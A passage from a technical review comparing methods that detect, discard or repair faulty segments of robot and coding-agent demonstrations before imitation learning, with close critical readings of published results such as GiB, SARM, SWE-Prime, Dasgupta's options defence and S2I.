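The gains were much larger on the three-stage broccoli task with a real robot arm. Two authors supplied 40 good demonstrations and 20 bad ones that imitated common user errors, since letting novices make mistakes with the robot would have been unsafe.

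| Training data | Pick up | Place | Close drawer | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 demonstrations | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Only the 40 good ones | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| LOF | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| DemInf | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| BED | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| GiB | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

GiB completed the full task in 28 of 40 attempts and BED in 18 of 40. A gap that large is unlikely to come only from chance variation between attempts. One explanation is that the sound parts of the bad demonstrations contain useful examples. GiB keeps these examples, but the policy trained on the 40 good demonstrations does not have them. Training on all 60 demonstrations also includes them, but the errors next to them cancel the benefit.

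The score of 0.15 for the good demonstrations alone is hard to reconcile with this explanation. BED keeps or removes whole demonstrations, so the best selection it can make, judged by the labels, is those same 40. If BED kept exactly those 40, two policies trained on identical data scored 0.15 and 0.45, and that difference of 0.30 is larger than GiB's lead over BED. If BED kept a different set, a selection with mistakes scored three times as high as the correct one. In that case, either the labels "good" and "bad" are poor indicators of what helps this policy, or something else differed between the tests.

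The policies trained on all the data and on the good demonstrations also had only 20 attempts each, although that can't explain a gap between 3 in 20 and 28 in 40. The robot result is promising, but one of its controls remains unexplained. Training each policy several more times and testing them in random order would show how much of GiB's advantage comes from its choice of subtasks.

### Two correct ways to hold a pot

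A single Gaussian seems a poor fit for a task with two correct methods. Suppose a feature records the gripper's position, with one handle of a pot at −1 and the other at +1, and half of the good demonstrations use each handle. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so a correct grasp of either handle has a distance of 1, while a gripper that closes on nothing halfway between them has a distance of 0.

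Sojib and colleagues tested a task of this kind with 20 demonstrations that used the left handle, 20 that used the right and 20 with errors. BED and DemInf both identified all 20 bad demonstrations. BED's learned features grouped the two correct methods together, apart from the errors, whereas other ways of learning features separated them. If both methods look alike in the learned features, the problem with the Gaussian disappears.

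This shows that neither method needs a majority by itself, at least when the two are equally common. It doesn't show what happens when 36 people use one handle and 4 use the other, which is closer to the tea-making case. The reported successes also concern whole demonstrations, whereas the gripper closing between the handles is an error within a subtask.

### How many subtasks to remove

The user must choose ρ, the number of subtasks GiB removes. On Square, which has 140 subtasks in total, success was highest at ρ = 40. Lower values kept errors in the data, and higher values discarded useful examples. On the mug task, with 180 subtasks, removing 30 or 40 gave similar results, but removing 50 or 60 lowered success.

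Sojib and colleagues found these values by training and testing a policy at each setting. Someone with a real robot who doesn't know how many errors the data contain would have to do the same, which takes far more work than running GiB once. With a fixed ρ, GiB also removes that many subtasks even from perfect data.

### Progress in place of agreement

Unlabelled recordings contain evidence besides agreement. SCIZOR, the step-level method from Zhang and colleagues, removes steps that make no progress towards completing the task. Its progress predictor needs no human labels because it trains on the recorded time between two images.

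The predictor still learns what normal progress looks like from the dataset, so the method still relies partly on the majority assumption. If most operators fumble for five seconds at the same grasp, the predictor learns that the grasp takes that long, and the fumbling counts as normal progress. The method would also miss edited action labels, because editing them doesn't change the images.

SCIZOR also removes redundant steps, those whose state and action together closely match others in the dataset. This conflicts with the assumption behind BED and GiB that close agreement is a sign of quality. Suppose seven demonstrations take the same correct action in the same state and three take different wrong ones. If the progress filter misses the errors and the redundancy filter then keeps only one of the seven correct steps, the dataset is left with three wrong actions and one correct action for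 that state.

The benefits outweighed this danger on Zhang and colleagues' data, where removing redundant steps produced most of SCIZOR's lead over DemInf on the recordings with human corrections. They reason that repetitive stretches reduce the share of everything else in the training data, so thinning them would give more weight to rare events such as the corrections. If so, that lead comes mainly from balancing the data, and much less from finding errors.

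### Weighting by a learned reward

*SARM* measures progress more carefully but requires human annotation. People mark the start and end of each stage in a set of recordings, and *SARM* calculates the average share of the total time each stage takes. If flattening a T-shirt takes 40% of the time on average and folding it takes the next 50%, then progress in every recording is 0.4 when the shirt is flat and 0.65 halfway through the folding, however long that operator took to flatten it. With labels based on elapsed time, the same flat shirt could have any value from 0.2 to 0.8.

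A model learns to predict this progress from images and the robot's joint positions. The policy then trains on all the data, with each short chunk of actions weighted by the progress that it makes:

r = φ(t + Δ) − φ(t)

Here φ is the predicted progress and Δ is the chunk length. Chunks that lose progress get weight 0, and those that gain more than a threshold κ get weight 1. In between, the weight rises linearly from 0 at two standard deviations below the average gain to 1 at two above. If the average gain is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, a gain of 0.01 gets weight 0.25 and a gain of 0.02 gets weight 0.5.

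This rule should handle recoveries better than a similarity test does. If an operator loses hold of a sleeve and picks it up again, both the slip and the pickup would count as unusual under GiB. This rule gives no weight to the slip, which reduces progress, but some weight to the pickup, which restores it.

The test used 200 hours of T-shirt folding demonstrations. The simplest filter keeps only those that took under two minutes, which leaves 20 hours. The table shows the number of successes out of 12 attempts after 40,000 training steps. ReWiND is an earlier reward model that uses elapsed time for its labels.

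| Training data | From a flat shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Under two minutes, equal weights | 7 | 0 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All, weighted by SARM's model | 10 | 8 |

With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the difference between 8 and 3, but not the difference between 8 and 0. So weighting chunks made the 200 hours useful, while plain cloning got almost nothing from them. Selecting short demonstrations helped with folding but not with the harder task, which includes flattening the shirt first.

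The quality of the reward model seems to matter a great deal. *SARM* also had both models classify 36 robot attempts as successful, partly successful or failed. The new model got 35 right and ReWiND got 27, and *SARM* attributes ReWiND's weaker results to its elapsed-time labels. Both models were trained partly on reversed footage, which shows what losing progress looks like. Without this footage, the new model got only 30 right, although its error on human demonstrations was no higher (0.008, compared with 0.009). Testing that version only on good demonstrations would therefore have missed its main weakness, recognising failure.

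*SARM* also depends on trusted data. The 200 hours of demonstrations needed no labels, but the reward model that scored them learned from checked recordings. Annotators marked serious mistakes, and the researchers excluded any recording that contained one or lacked a stage before training the model. *SARM2* (2026) notes that models of this kind need new annotations for every task, and aims to avoid this with a single model that recognises 22 general types of action and works across tasks.

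### Segments of software work

Language-model agents that fix software bugs also learn from demonstrations. Each demonstration is a sequence of commands, file edits and the computer's responses. Fine-tuning a model to reproduce the agent's commands and edits is behaviour cloning with text as the action. Developers usually keep every demonstration in which the final program passes its tests, but *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that passing the tests gives no information about the quality of individual steps.

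Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prime*, filter such recordings twice. They began with 32,161 successful ones, all generated by a single large model. The first filter gives each recording the average of five scores:

- whether the agent inspected the code before editing it and tested it afterwards
- how often its commands worked, relative to other recordings
- whether it avoided repeating the same command immediately
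- whether it avoided looking up the answer in the project's history
- how closely it kept to the size of the reference solution, the fix that the software's developers had made

For the last score, an agent gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 if it changed two files and 20 lines where the reference changed one file and 10 lines. Zheng and colleagues then keep the best 10% of recordings, spread across different types of fault.

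In the second filter, a language model groups consecutive steps that share a purpose, such as tracing where the program uses a certain function, into segments. Long recordings don't fit into the model at once, so it reads them in windows and carries the last, possibly unfinished segment of each window into the next. It then scores every segment from 0 to 10 for its contribution to the final fix, how easily another model could learn from it, and any risky behaviour. Segments that score below 7 stay in the recording as context so that later actions still make sense, but they don't count towards the training loss.

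The language model has access to the reference solution while it scores, so it has a trusted answer even without a trusted demonstration of how to reach it. This makes the problem easier than GiB's, and few robot tasks have an equivalent answer to use.

Zheng and colleagues trained three models and tested them on the real software faults in SWE-Bench Verified (500 tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (731 tasks). The table shows the percentage of faults each model fixed.

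| Model and test | All successful recordings | First filter only | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Verified | 36.8 | 34.6 | 39.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Verified | 41.4 | 43.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | 51.0 | 50.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, Pro | 16.8 | 17.1 | 18.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Pro | 24.6 | 23.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Pro | 31.1 | 30.9 | 34.8 |

Training on selected whole recordings, which made up a tenth of the data, roughly matched training on everything, with slightly better results in two cases and slightly worse results in four. Adding the segment filter improved all six results by 1.8 to 7.8 points, so the method's consistent advantage over the full dataset comes entirely from that filter. Models trained with both filters also needed 4 to 13 fewer steps per task on average than models trained on all the recordings. These results are stronger evidence for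 judging segments than GiB's simulated results, because the segment filter improved performance in every comparison.

Some of the individual gains are small. The 3-point improvement for Qwen3-Coder on 500 tasks amounts to 15 more faults fixed, which could be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues also used that model and test to choose the threshold, so only the other five results are independent checks.

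In the same tuning experiment, Qwen3-Coder fixed 53.2% of faults with a threshold of 7, but 46.8% with 5, 49.6% with 8 and 47.0% with 9. With no segment filter it fixed 50.2%, more than with thresholds of 5, 8 or 9. A threshold of 8 or 9 may well exclude too many useful segments. The low score at 5 is harder to explain, because that setting excludes fewer segments than 7 does, so its result should fall between those for 7 and for no filter. Either the results vary by several points between training runs, or removing only the worst segments does some harm.

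## Discarding corrupted segments and learning from the rest

When a segment fails the test, the simplest response is to leave it out. Behaviour cloning can still train on the rest of the recording because it treats each state-action pair as a separate example. The effect of the gap depends on whether other demonstrations cover the same part of the task. If one operator fumbles a grasp and fifty others perform it well, the policy learns to grasp from the fifty. But if nearly every recording goes wrong at the grasp, few good examples remain, and the policy reaches the object without having learned what to do there.

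The first of these situations requires no special method. Zhang and colleagues removed single steps and trained one ordinary policy on the rest. Their method, SCIZOR, removed 29.6% of the steps on simulated tasks with operators of mixed skill, 15.8% on a large collection of real-robot recordings and 7.9% on the recordings that mix a policy's actions with human corrections. Success rates were 5.4, 8.1 and 32.9 percentage points higher, respectively, than with training on all the data. Deleting the same share of steps at random gave success rates 16.1 points lower than SCIZOR's on average, so the gain came from the choice of steps and not from the smaller dataset.

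Each training example in SCIZOR keeps its observation history and its sequence of later actions, including any rejected steps. Some bad actions therefore stay in the training data, but policies that use observation history don't have to train on sequences with gaps.

### One policy for each stage

In the second situation, a whole stage is missing, so the data for that stage must come from another source. Dasgupta trains a separate policy for each stage, so that the stages can learn from different recordings. Each policy, together with the states where it may start and the states where it ends, is called an option. In LunarLander, one option might bring the spacecraft from its random starting position down to half that height, and a second might take it from there to the pad. The first could learn from suspect recordings that passed the test, and the second from trusted ones.

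If the first option ends in a state from which the second never learned to act, the spacecraft may crash even though both policies work well separately. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, compares a good stage policy to a funnel because it brings a wide range of starting states to a narrow range of end states. Several such policies work reliably in sequence if the end states of each are among the starting states the next can handle.

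Cloning does not train a policy to narrow its range of states in this way, so a cloned option tends to end in as wide a range of states as its demonstrations did, and its own errors widen that range. Cutting recordings into equal parts by time widens it further, since at step 125 one spacecraft may be high and slow and another low and fast.

Dasgupta (2021), in *Using options to improve robustness of imitation learning against adversarial attacks*, first proposed options as a defence against an expert who gives incorrect demonstrations from time to time. In tests on a game, the options method resisted both random and strategic changes to the demonstrations better than conventional reinforcement learning did. The 2023 paper added the test for segments and the LunarLander experiments. Its two algorithms together work as follows:

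1. Divide every demonstration into two or three equal parts.
2. Compare each part with the same part of a trusted demonstration, and accept or reject it using the classifier and the return override.
3. Clone one policy per stage from the accepted parts, and record the states where those parts start and end.
4. To perform the task, run the first option until it reaches one of its end states.
5. Switch to an option whose start states lie near the state just reached, and continue until the task is over.

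The pseudocode trains a policy only for stages with accepted parts, so nothing would control the spacecraft during a stage with none. Yet the results include good landings in settings where the classifier rejected every part. The experiments must have used some policy there, most likely one trained on the trusted demonstrations.

The pseudocode also gives the agent a new current state at each join, presumably a start state of the next option. A simulator can do this by resetting the spacecraft's position and speed, but a physical robot can't jump to a new position. If the experiments did reset the spacecraft, the published rewards leave out most of the performance lost in joining two policies. If that line of pseudocode only looks up the nearest demonstrated state, the next policy has to start from a state slightly different from the demonstrated ones.

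### Joining policies on a real robot

When robots learn the stages of a task separately, the transitions between stages are a serious source of failure. *LodeStar* (2025) calls these hand-off failures and lists earlier remedies. Some retrain each skill to cover the states where the previous one ends, some reward skills for meeting at the boundary, and one learns an extra policy to move between them. These remedies typically require extensive practice in the environment, annotated demonstrations or heavy computation. *Long-VLA* (2025) found the same weakness in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. The models succeeded less often at a subtask when they began it straight after other subtasks than when they began from a state like those in training.

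Tamura, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillWeave*, measured the cost of the joins and found a way to reduce it without further training. They recorded 100 demonstrations of each stage separately and trained one diffusion policy per stage. For the stage that comes next, they collect the first few states of every demonstration and measure how far any state s is from them:

d(s) = average distance from s to its K nearest start states

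Near the end of a stage, the current policy generates several different action sequences from random noise. The robot carries out the sequence predicted to end with the lowest d, then takes a new observation and repeats the process. The next policy takes over once d falls below a threshold. Until then, every movement comes from the current policy, so the robot keeps to behaviour that the policy has learned.

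The robot attempted each of three tasks 20 times with steering and 20 times without: turning a cube in its hand, unscrewing a nut and storing it, and preparing a kettle. With steering, it succeeded 9, 3 and 4 times, or 16 out of 60 overall (27%). Without steering, the same policies succeeded 2, 0 and 1 times, or 3 out of 60 (5%). The differences on the nut and kettle tasks could each be due to chance, but the overall difference is too large for that.

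Most of the remaining failures occurred within the stages rather than at the joins between them. For the nut task, the three stages succeeded 85%, 75% and 30% of the time when tested separately, so with perfect joins the robot would complete the whole task about 19% of the time (0.85 × 0.75 × 0.30). It succeeded 15% of the time, which is 79% of that limit. Averaged over the three tasks, Tamura and colleagues reached 87% of the limit with steering and 14% without.

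Their distance compares only the positions of the robot's wrist, arm and hand. A hand in the correct pose would pass even if the nut had fallen on the table. In recordings with corrupted segments, a stage may end with the object dropped or misplaced, so a check on the join would also have to include the object.

### Rewards with two parts

There are no such losses at the joins in LunarLander. Dasgupta lists 27 settings in which demonstrations were divided into halves, covering the directed attack at the beginning, the directed attack at the end and the gradient-based attack, each at nine levels of corruption.

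| Settings | Verdict | Median reward after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 with η = 0.3 | Both halves kept | 266 to 275, the same as before |
| 12 with η = 0.6 or 0.9 | Both halves rejected | 268.76 every time |
| 6 with η = 0.6 or 0.9 | One half kept | About 270.4 on average |

Twelve policies, each trained on a differently altered dataset, would be unlikely to earn the same reward to two decimal places. Most likely, a single set of policies, trained only on clean demonstrations, produced all twelve results.

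That makes it possible to separate the effect of excluding suspect data from the effect of keeping sound segments, which the paper reports together. Across the 18 settings with η of 0.6 or 0.9, the undefended policies had an average reward of −182. The defence raised this to 269, a gain of about 450 points. If the clean policies had controlled both halves in all 18 settings, the average would have been 268.76. Keeping sound segments therefore added about half a point, and excluding the suspect data produced the rest of the gain.

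Excluding bad data is still a useful defence, since the undefended spacecraft mostly crashed. But anyone with enough trusted demonstrations to train a good lander could get nearly the same protection by ignoring the suspect recordings. Scores in the lightly attacked settings ranged from 266 to 275, so the half-point difference is not evidence that the kept halves helped.

### What early and late attacks leave behind

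The verdicts depend strongly on where the attack occurs. In the earlier example of 1,000 demonstrations, an attacker alters 75 of the 250 steps in 600 of them. If those steps come at the end, all 1,000 first halves are untouched, and keeping them saves 125,000 sound steps. The rejected second halves contain the 45,000 altered steps and 80,000 unaltered ones.

An attack at the beginning alters the first 75 steps instead and leaves every action in the second half unchanged. The classifier still usually rejects both halves. That makes sense if Dasgupta re-executed the demonstrations with the altered actions, because the spacecraft would then start the second half in the wrong place. If Dasgupta only edited the recorded actions, rejecting the second half would be a mistake.

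Whether such second halves are worth keeping depends on how the actions in them were chosen. If the expert program was still choosing the actions, they show it recovering from a bad start, which is the kind of example Yue and colleagues try to save. If the attack replayed the original actions from the wrong position, many of those actions are now wrong as well.

Dasgupta's verdicts apply to a whole dataset at once, so rejecting both halves discards the 400 demonstrations the attacker never touched along with the 600 it altered. In this example, 250,000 steps are lost to remove 45,000 bad ones. Discarding only the altered demonstrations would have removed 150,000 steps, so here the segment method wastes more data than the cruder method it was meant to improve on.

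Dividing the demonstrations exposed some corruption that the classifier otherwise missed. In some settings, it accepted the demonstrations as a whole but rejected one or more of their parts. The gradient-based attack with η = 0.9 and γ = 0.3, which cut the undefended reward to 131, may be one example, but the paper's two tables are inconsistent on whether the classifier accepted those demonstrations as a whole.

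The result could also be explained by how readily the test rejected halves at η = 0.3. A test that rejects so readily will catch some corruption that the whole-demonstration test misses, even if it is no better at telling good data from bad.

### Three parts, and the price of dividing

Splitting into thirds adds a second join. In Dasgupta's three-part test, which used the gradient-based attack, the reward was 255.52 when the classifier rejected all three parts, compared with 268.76 when it rejected both halves. If the policies in both cases were trained on clean demonstrations, the 13-point drop might come from the extra join, from having less training data for each policy, or from chance variation between training runs.

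The single join in the two-part chain seems to have barely lowered its score. The chain scored 268.76, within the range of 266 to 275 that undivided policies reached on lightly altered data. The loss was much smaller than Tamura and colleagues saw on a real robot without steering. LunarLander has no object to grasp or drop between stages, and a reset at the join, if there was one, would have removed the problem.

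When the classifier kept one of the three parts, the rewards were 271.09 and 275.60, up to 20 points above the result with none kept. This is the paper's best evidence that a kept segment can help, perhaps because it gave one of the three policies more examples. But these rewards only match those of a single undivided policy, so the kept segment may only have made up for the reward lost by dividing the task. With one median per setting, the improvement could also be due to chance.

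At η = 0.3, the return override kept a large share of the data from being discarded, but this may not have raised the reward. Without the override, clean policies could have taken over the rejected stages and scored about 269 there too, about the same as the policies trained on the saved data.

### Theorem 2 and Lemma 3

Dasgupta also aims to show, with Theorem 2 and Lemma 3, that training on "repaired" demonstrations, which leave out the rejected parts, makes better use of the data without making the policy worse. In proving Theorem 2, Dasgupta considers what happens when the policy changes its action in a state, but leaves out how the new action affects the states that follow.

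This omission matters a great deal in LunarLander. Suppose the spacecraft is falling fast and will land safely if it fires the main engine once, but crash if it does nothing. Doing nothing earns 0.3 points more at that step because it saves fuel, but the spacecraft then misses the 320 points for landing and loses another 100 for crashing.

A standard result called the performance difference lemma does count these later effects. In the form given in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), the difference in value between a new policy π′ and an old policy π is

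V(π′) − V(π) = Σₜ Σₛ dₜ(s) Σₐ [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] Qₜ(s, a)

Here dₜ(s) is the probability that the old policy is in state s at step t. Qₜ(s, a) is the expected total reward from step t onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the new policy. The derivation in *Performance Difference Lemma* compares the two policies one step at a time and adds up the differences.

Suppose the old policy in the example fires the engine and the new one does nothing, but they are otherwise identical. If no more fuel is needed, Q is 320 − 0.3 = 319.7 for firing and −100 for doing nothing. The formula gives −100 − 319.7 = −419.7, whereas counting only the reward at that step gives +0.3. A proof that counts only that reward can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

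Theorem 2 would hold under the stronger assumption that, in every state the old policy visits, the new policy's choice has at least as high an average Q as the old policy's. No term in the sum would then be negative, so the value couldn't fall. Dasgupta's test doesn't establish this. It compares paths and actions with a trusted example, but Ciftci and colleagues showed with their criticality scores that a small deviation from that kind of example can be harmless in one state and cause failure in another.

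A chain of options can also fail where one option hands over to the next. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on improving policies in reinforcement learning, notes that performance can degrade when a new policy visits certain states more often without having trained on them. The same can happen between options. Suppose the kept first halves teach the spacecraft to descend a little faster than the trusted pilot did. The first option might use less fuel than before, and the second might land perfectly from the heights and speeds in its own training data. But if the first now hands over the spacecraft too low and too fast for the second, the landing as a whole gets worse even though the first stage improved.

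Keeping the half of a demonstration judged sound leaves more training examples than discarding all of it, but those examples improve the policy only if they are in fact sound and cover states that the other data cover poorly. A thousand more examples of a descent that the policy already performs well would increase the amount of data used but not the reward.

### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how well a policy performs for a given amount of demonstration data. Measuring it requires training on different amounts, but Dasgupta used 1,000 demonstrations in every altered dataset. The experiment shows that the defence restores performance at that size, but not whether it would do so with fewer demonstrations, such as 500 or ten.

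1,000 is probably far too many to reveal a difference in this game. In *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) trained policies on small sets of clean LunarLander demonstrations. They repeated each test 50 times with different demonstrations and starting parameters. On their scale, 0 is the return of a random policy (−452 points) and 1 is the demonstrator's (272 points). The table shows the results for behaviour cloning, with the last column giving them in points.

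| Clean demonstrations | Scaled return | Points, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | −36 |
| 3 | 0.869 | 177 |
| 7 | 0.938 | 227 |
| 10 | 0.961 | 243 |
| 15 | 0.968 | 249 |

In Jarrett and colleagues' experiments, three demonstrations were enough to reach most of the demonstrator's performance, and going from 10 to 15 added almost nothing. Their experts and network settings differed from Dasgupta's, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But even at η = 0.9, Dasgupta's datasets contain 100 unaltered demonstrations, many times more than Jarrett and colleagues needed. A policy trained on a trusted set of any reasonable size is already close to its maximum performance before any rescued segments are added.

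The kept segments could help more if the trusted set were very small or the task were harder. With three trusted demonstrations, a policy like those of Jarrett and colleagues would start almost 100 points below the demonstrator. On the harder task of BeamRider, an Atari shooting game played from screen images, cloning from 15 demonstrations reached only 0.40 on the same scale, although the results varied widely.

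A test of sample efficiency would use the same suspect recordings with trusted sets of different sizes. At each size, it would compare policies trained on three datasets: the trusted demonstrations alone, the trusted demonstrations plus the suspect ones that passed as a whole, and the trusted demonstrations plus every accepted segment. The difference between the second and third would measure the effect of dividing the recordings into segments. Zhang and colleagues got their gains without options, so the test would also train both a single policy and a chain of options on the third dataset to show whether options are needed.

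## Repairing corrupted segments

Discarding a corrupted segment removes its states from the training data, so a policy that makes the same mistake has fewer examples of how to recover. Repair is meant to keep those states and pair them with better actions, or to replace false readings with estimates of the true ones. It also keeps the recording whole, so a single policy can learn the entire task instead of separate options that must be joined.

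The right repair depends on how the error arose. An edited record needs new action labels. If a sensor fault affected only the recording, the states need correcting. If the robot actually took a wrong path, a repair can still teach the policy what to do from the states along that path.

### Selecting segments with three expert demonstrations

S2I, the method from Chen and colleagues that cuts recordings at keyframes, repairs only the segments that fail a test. The test needs three expert demonstrations for reference, and the policy does not train on them. S2I represents each segment by its first camera image, with the gripper's path drawn on it to show how well the robot moved, and its last camera image, which shows whether the action worked. A network turns the two images into a list of 256 numbers.

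Three demonstrations are too few to train this network, so S2I creates 500 good and 500 bad variants of each. The good variants show the original path from other viewpoints. The bad ones add noise to the path or pair it with the wrong final image. Training pulls examples of the same kind together and pushes good and bad ones apart, as in L2D. A new segment then takes a vote among its 64 nearest labelled examples, in which closer examples count for more:

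share of good votes = Σ over good neighbours of e^(−d) / Σ over all neighbours of e^(−d)

Here d is the distance from the segment to the neighbour, and S2I accepts the segment if the good votes' share of the total is at least 0.5. With 30 good neighbours at distance 0.5 and 34 bad ones at distance 1, the good votes add up to 18.2 and the bad ones to 12.5. The good share is 0.59, so S2I accepts the segment even though most of its neighbours are bad.

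All of S2I's bad examples are artificial. Added noise resembles an unsteady hand and a mismatched image resembles a failed action, but a smooth movement to a slightly wrong place may resemble neither. In simulations where the policy receives numbers instead of images, S2I uses blank pictures, so its rating of a segment depends only on the drawn path.

### Removing a detour

S2I repairs a rejected segment in two stages. It first looks for a more direct path through the recorded positions of the gripper. Starting from the first point, it moves to the nearest remaining point that lies within 75° of the direction to the segment's last point, and repeats this until it reaches the end. If no point lies within 75°, it moves to the nearest one that is at least as far away as the longest single step in the segment.

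In the second stage, S2I gives new actions to the steps it left out. If each action is a target position, S2I gives every step the action recorded just before the next kept point. The table shows the result for a gripper that should move in a straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 0) but drifts to one side.

| Step | Position | Recorded target | Kept? | Target after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes | (1, 0) |
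| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Yes | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | No | (2, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | No | (2, 0) |
| 5 | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | No | (2, 0) |
| 6 | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | No | (2, 0) |
| 7 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | Yes | (3, 0) |
| 8 | (3, 0) | End | Yes | End |

At step 2, the point (1, 1) lies at 90° to the direction of the end, so the algorithm rules it out. The points (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0) lie within the limit, and (2, 0) is the nearest. After relabelling, the policy learns from steps 3 to 6 to return to the line from places beside it instead of making the detour. These steps are much like the examples that DAgger gets by querying an expert.

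Some of the repaired actions are movements that nobody recorded. The repaired action from (1, 2) covers a distance of 2.2 in one step, whereas every recorded step covers 1. The calculation also uses only the gripper's position. If there was a cup between (1, 0) and (2, 0), the operator was right to go around it, and the repaired action would drive the arm into it.

The repair also takes the end of the segment as its goal, so it can't correct a segment that ends in the wrong place. If the gripper closes beside a handle instead of on it, the policy learns to reach the same wrong position more directly. The repair is also unsuitable for edited records, because it copies recorded actions. If an attacker had changed the action at step 6, steps 2 to 6 would all receive the altered action.

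The algorithm as printed doesn't remove every detour. For example, a gripper might move from (0, 0) to (2, 0), back to (1, 0) and then on to (3, 0). The algorithm doesn't require the next point to come later in the recording, so it picks the four points in order of position and keeps them all. Relabelling then changes nothing, and the unnecessary step back stays in the data.

### Selection and repair compared

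Chen and colleagues tested each part of S2I on six simulated datasets from operators of mixed skill. The datasets contained 10 or 30 demonstrations of lifting a cube, 30 or 100 of moving a can, and about 50 or 150 of the Square task. They trained the policy with a form of behaviour cloning that includes a memory of earlier steps. The table shows the average relative change in success rate compared with training on the original data, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%.

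| Segments to discard or repair | Discard | Remove detours | Remove detours and relabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with no selection | – | −41.8% | −27.5% |
| All those in rejected demonstrations | +0.8% | −1.6% | +14.2% |
| Rejected segments only | +1.8% | +7.0% | +17.1% |

Discarding the rejected data barely helped, whether whole demonstrations or only segments were removed. Most of the gain came from repair, and the largest part of that came from relabelling. This supports the idea that the states along a detour are worth keeping. In the same tests, removing every demonstration from the least skilled operators lowered success by 12.2%, probably because these datasets were too small to lose nearly half their data.

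Repairing every segment, including the good ones, lowered the success rate on all six datasets. On the larger Square dataset, it fell from 65.2% to about 16%, even with relabelling. Chen and colleagues explain that good segments are already close to the best path, so changing them can only do harm. A curved path may also be the right one, for example when a gripper has to come down on a rod from above.

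The case for selecting by segment is weaker than the case for repair. With relabelling, segment selection did better than demonstration selection on four datasets and worse on two, and the averages are only 3 points apart. The gains also look larger than they are when reported in relative terms. Across the six datasets, the full method raised average success from 61.0% to 69.2%, or 8.2 percentage points. On the smaller can dataset, success rose from 46.0% to 67.2%, and without that dataset the average relative gain is 11.3%.

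The full S2I method improved a diffusion policy by only about 6% in simulation, but some gains on a real robot were much larger. Trained on 25 expert and 25 poor demonstrations, a diffusion policy moved a tissue into a container in 13 of 20 attempts with S2I and 2 of 20 without it. Another policy, RISE, succeeded in 18 of 20 either way. These trials compared the full method with no processing, so they don't show how much the repair added.

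### A later test of S2I's selection

S2I did badly when Sojib and colleagues compared it with GiB in 2026. The table compares the success of diffusion policies trained on all the data with that of policies trained only on the segments that S2I accepted.

| Task | All data | Accepted by S2I |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Mug | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Coffee | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Kitchen | 0.79 | 0.69 |
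| Mean | 0.65 | 0.39 |

On the real robot, the S2I policy never succeeded. Sojib and colleagues suspect that camera calibration was the cause. S2I needs the camera's exact position to draw the gripper's path on the image, and they used the camera's default values, which are not generally accurate. A path drawn in the wrong place could make a good segment look bad. But calibration error is unlikely to explain the simulated results, since a simulator can supply the camera's exact position.

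In these tests, Sojib and colleagues used S2I only to choose which segments to leave out of training, as GiB does, and did not apply its repair. Chen and colleagues had found that this kind of selection gives little benefit by itself, but in their tests it never lowered success by more than 7.7% on any dataset. The fall from 0.73 to 0.10 on the coffee task is much larger. One possible cause is that S2I rejected most examples of one stage, which would leave the policy unable to complete the task.

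The repair might have restored some of the lost success, because it would have kept every state in the training set. But if S2I rejected many good segments, the repair would have changed those too, and Chen and colleagues' results show that changing good segments can do a lot of damage.

### Rebuilding corrupted steps

*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repairs recordings in which some of the numbers are wrong. It is for offline reinforcement learning, where the recordings include rewards as well as states and actions. The learner uses the rewards to find better behaviour than the average of what it was shown, without trying out actions itself. Behaviour cloning has no rewards to learn from, so the results may not carry over to it directly.

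ADG uses diffusion models, the kind of model behind diffusion policies. Training starts by mixing random noise ε into a piece of data x:

xₖ = √ᾱₖ x + √(1 − ᾱₖ) ε

As the noise level k rises from 1 to 100, ᾱₖ falls from nearly 1 towards 0, so at high levels the data almost disappears. The network learns to predict the noise ε from xₖ. To produce clean data, it starts from a noisy sample and removes the predicted noise a little at a time.

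If some of the training data is corrupted, an ordinary diffusion model eventually learns to reproduce the corruption. ADG avoids this by training its detector only at levels of 30 and above, where the added noise mostly hides the difference between clean and corrupted data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, shows how this works. If the corruption is random with standard deviation ι, the divergence for each recorded number is

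½ (ln f + 1/f − 1), where f = 1 + ι² ᾱₖ / (1 − ᾱₖ)

With ι = 0.5, this is 0.24 when ᾱₖ is 0.9 and 0.012 when ᾱₖ is 0.5. A higher starting level therefore protects the detector better but also hides more of the real data. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a starting level of 30 led to fewer false accepts than 15 or 50.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train the detector on short slices of the recordings, each made up of one step with the five steps before it and the five after it.
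2. Use the detector to predict the noise in each unaltered slice. If the squared size of the prediction for the middle step is above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, classify that step as corrupted.
3. Train a second diffusion model, the denoiser, at all noise levels. Count only the steps judged clean towards its loss.
4. Run the denoiser on the slice around each corrupted step, and replace that step with the result.

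The detector needs the neighbouring steps as input. When Liu and colleagues gave it single steps, both detection and repair were much worse. Results improved as they added neighbouring steps, up to three on either side. Using one model for both jobs also gave worse results than using two separate models, probably because the two kinds of training interfere with each other.

### Results under random and adversarial corruption

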